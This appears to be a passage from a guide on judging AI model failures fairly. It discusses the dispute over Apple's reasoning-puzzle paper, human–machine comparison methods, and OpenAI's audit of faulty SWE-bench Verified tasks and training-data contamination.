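| Unsolvable item | The scan lacks the page with the notice clause | Have someone solve it from the same scan |
| Unequal instructions | The junior lawyer saw three worked examples and the model saw none | Give both the same help |
| Chance | The model tried once and failed | Repeat the question |

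A tester can start by having a competent person answer the failed questions using only the material the model received. This can expose a wrong key, an unclear question or a missing page. The tester should also check some of the accepted answers, because correcting only the mistakes that lowered the model's score would make the score too high. In a conversation, the tester should consider whether the model misjudged what the user wanted, as Liu and colleagues argued about sharded tasks.

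### Apple's four puzzles

Several of these faults came up in a public argument over a paper from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a resting place. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
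- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space. The shortest solution has (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat. An actor can't be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared reasoning models with similar models without the extra reasoning, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off. Each model gave 25 answers at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero on large ones. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to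 reason less, although most were well below their output limit. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

A sudden fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model lacks a method. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and one wrong move spoils the solution. A model with a 99% chance of getting each move right would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven and 0.6% with nine.

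Claude must have made more errors per move on the eight-disk puzzle than on the five-disk one. It solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. If that means 95% of the time, a model with the same error rate per move would solve the eight-disk puzzle about 66% of the time, but nearly all the eight-disk solutions Claude tried in its reasoning were wrong.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

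Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the collapse came mostly from the design of the test. The clearest fault was in River Crossing. Apple's researchers used a three-person boat for all the larger puzzles. With that boat, puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution, yet the models received zero for not solving them.

Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those sizes and pointed out that most of the models had already collapsed at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. The impossible items were a serious fault in the test, but they did not cause the failures on smaller puzzles.

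Lawsen also argued that models cut long Tower of Hanoi solutions short to save space. But at about ten tokens per move, an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, and even a 12-disk solution would fit within the 64,000 tokens Claude had. After correcting an earlier calculation that had put the limit much lower, Lawsen suggested that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write.

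The position of the first mistake is better evidence. On the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255. A model that had stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list of moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) also reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models collapsed by eight disks although no answer reached the output limit, but each test was run only once.

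Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are well known and probably appear in the training data, so a model could reproduce the method without being able to carry it out move by move. This is consistent with their earlier finding that models given the method in the prompt still failed at about the same puzzle size.

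The Blocks World prompt required the fewest possible moves, but the grader accepted any valid solution. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding a valid one, so a model that followed the instructions might have wasted effort on a requirement that was not graded.

### What later tests settled

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of River Crossing, ten times each. It reliably moved 100 pairs across in a boat with four places. That takes 197 crossings, but the method is simple: two pairs cross and one pair rows back, repeatedly, so no actor ever leaves their agent. Gemini had most trouble with four or five pairs and three places in the boat. It had little trouble with two or three pairs and two places, so the failures at three pairs were specific to the models Apple had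 tested.

The same researchers asked Gemini for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to avoid long answers. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so output limits can't be the whole explanation.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, helped show what was going wrong. They put the solution method in the prompt and asked for each move in a separate conversation, giving only the current position. In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate on any single step was at most 8%, low enough for a vote among several attempts to remove most errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, by splitting up the work and using voting.

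Voting did not fix the models' failures on Checker Jumping, because in a few positions they answered wrongly more than half the time. These positions differed from model to model. Pushkin and Abbé got better results by having the models look eight moves ahead whenever their answers differed. With this lookahead, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle every time with 16 checkers of each colour and 80% of the time with 17, which takes at least 323 moves.

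These results support a narrower conclusion than Apple's. The models could often state the method and make the individual moves, but could not reliably carry out a long procedure in one go. That weakness has persisted. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested models on a logic task in which they had to use all the earlier steps to find the next one. Small and frontier models both became much less accurate as the number of earlier steps grew, but letting them write and run code largely prevented this.

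Whether a test should let the model run code depends on the claim being tested. Apple's researchers compare their test to a mathematics exam that bans software because the teacher wants to see whether the student understands. A company whose staff use a model that can run code needs to know how it performs with code.

### Comparing models with people

Psychologists have long had to compare minds that can't take the same test in the same way. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect things to fall but are too clumsy to show it when they handle toys.

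Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines need similar care, and suggests three ways to make them fairer, using examples from image recognition.

One way to tell a model's failure from a fault in the test is to give the model a human limitation. Tiny changes to a picture can make a model label a cat as a dog, although people see no difference. When researchers put a simulation of the human retina in front of the model, the changes needed to fool it became visible, and people who saw the picture briefly also tended to call the cat a dog.

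Another way to tell a model's failure from a fault in the test is to give people the same limitation as the machine. Some programs label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle". People would normally describe such a pattern as bars and swirls, but the programs could choose only from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from labels on that list, they agreed with the programs more often than chance.

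A fair comparison of people and programs sometimes needs different test material for each. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks past a certain size. Programs' accuracy also dropped sharply when the patches were chosen to suit them. It had seemed to decline gradually in earlier tests because researchers had chosen those patches to suit people.

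A difference that remains after such adjustments is stronger evidence that the model lacks an ability. Nine image-recognition programs did little better than guessing at judging whether two shapes were the same, although they could learn other relations, such as whether one shape was inside another. Neither difficulty detecting the shapes nor a restricted list of labels could explain that result.

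Unequal instructions have also distorted comparisons between language models and people. In a nested sentence such as "The keys that the man near the lifts is holding are mine", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", despite the nouns in between. Millière and Rathkopf describe a 2022 study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models were given only the sentences.

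Andrew Lampinen repeated the comparison in 2023 and put a few examples in the models' prompts. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The models may have learned from the examples, but people may also have learned from practice. The original gap was therefore poor evidence that the models couldn't handle nested grammar.

A tester who can't make the conditions identical should list the remaining differences. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compares people with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same puzzle boards with the same basic instructions. It states that the format of some sequences differed and that the models had no tools, retries or feedback. It also reports on a second prompt that told the models to answer as a human participant would.

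### SWE-bench Verified: faults in both directions

A test can be both unfair to a model and too generous to it. Three experts reviewed each of the 500 coding problems in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI released it in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

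They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In about a third, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make a diagram program read Python's type hints, and its tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One of these tasks came from a software change that fixed three problems, but the description covered only one.

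The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones a model had failed, much as Google DeepMind did when it picked the simple questions for Humanity's First Exam. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every sound problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room for improvement on the sound problems.

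Some models probably passed the faulty tests because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which made up about six percentage points of its score. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly request, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. OpenAI does not estimate how many problems each model had seen, so nobody can subtract the effect from a score.

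Because the audit covered problems that o3 had trouble with, it was likely to find tests that were too strict and miss ones that were too lax. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed, which is strong evidence of lax tests. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) contains a simpler example. Its rules for Checker Jumping allow a checker to jump only over one of the other colour, but its published grading program accepts a jump over either colour.

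The software around a model can also change its score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "flawed", reports that an upgrade to the tools, environments and token limits in February 2026 raised models' scores significantly. A model tested after the upgrade could therefore score higher than one tested before it without being more capable.

### What a pattern of failures suggests

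Once the tester has ruled out the obvious faults, the pattern of right and wrong answers can narrow down the cause. To get a usable pattern, the tester needs to run each variant several times and include a control question that is as similar as possible to the test question but does not require the ability under test.

| Result | Most likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Right on some attempts at the same question, and more often than guessing would produce | The model has the ability but uses it unreliably | Measure pass^k and see whether a majority vote helps |
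| Always right on some variants and always wrong on others | Brittleness, or variants that differ in difficulty | Give the variants to people and change one detail at a time |
| Wrong on every variant, but right on the control | The ability is missing under these conditions | Try other prompts, more reasoning and tools before making a broader claim |
| Wrong on the control too | A fault in the test, or trouble with another skill that both questions need | Repair the test or examine that skill separately |

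For Tower of Hanoi, the tester could have the model copy out a correct list of 255 moves as a control. If it lost its place, its failure on the puzzle could come from trouble with long lists, and would be little evidence of poor planning. For the lease test, the tester could ask for a date that appears in the same document and needs no calculation.

A dispute over letter puzzles shows why a test needs a control. Models did well at completing letter patterns in the ordinary alphabet but worse in a shuffled one. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version also requires counting positions, which models did poorly without tools. To check for this, a tester could leave out the analogy and ask which letter comes two places after a given letter in the shuffled alphabet.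 A model that failed this question would have a problem with counting, whatever its ability to reason by analogy.

The third row of the table needs the most caution. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. The required answer format can also hide an ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that can't produce an answer in that format but still assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one.

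### When a published failure goes out of date

The claim that AI can't find its way through a maze may be true of one model and false of another released the same year. *CheeseBench* (2026) tests language models on tasks that psychologists designed for rodents. In one maze, the best model with downloadable weights succeeded 10% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 90% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded every time. On a different task, a downloadable model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, reached 95%, while most of the leading commercial models scored between 10% and 40%.

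Newer models also do better on problems like Blocks World. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro succeed on similar planning problems with towers of blocks. A report of a failure should therefore give the model's full name and version, the date, the prompt, the reasoning setting and any tools. The date matters because results can change under the same model name, as Sora 2's did.

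A model can also stop failing on a famous example because it trained on that example, even though it still has the underlying weakness. An image model might then draw thirteen eggs correctly but still put the wrong number of buttons on a coat.

To find out whether a newer model has lost a weakness or only learned the famous example of it, a tester can write 20 new questions that need the same ability and keep them private. If the model gets the famous example right but often fails the new questions, it has probably learned the example. If it gets all 20 right, the weakness could still affect up to about 14% of such questions, so a larger test is needed to claim that the weakness is gone. The tester should also give the new questions to the older model that failed the original, if it is still available. If the older model passes too, the questions may be too easy to detect the weakness.
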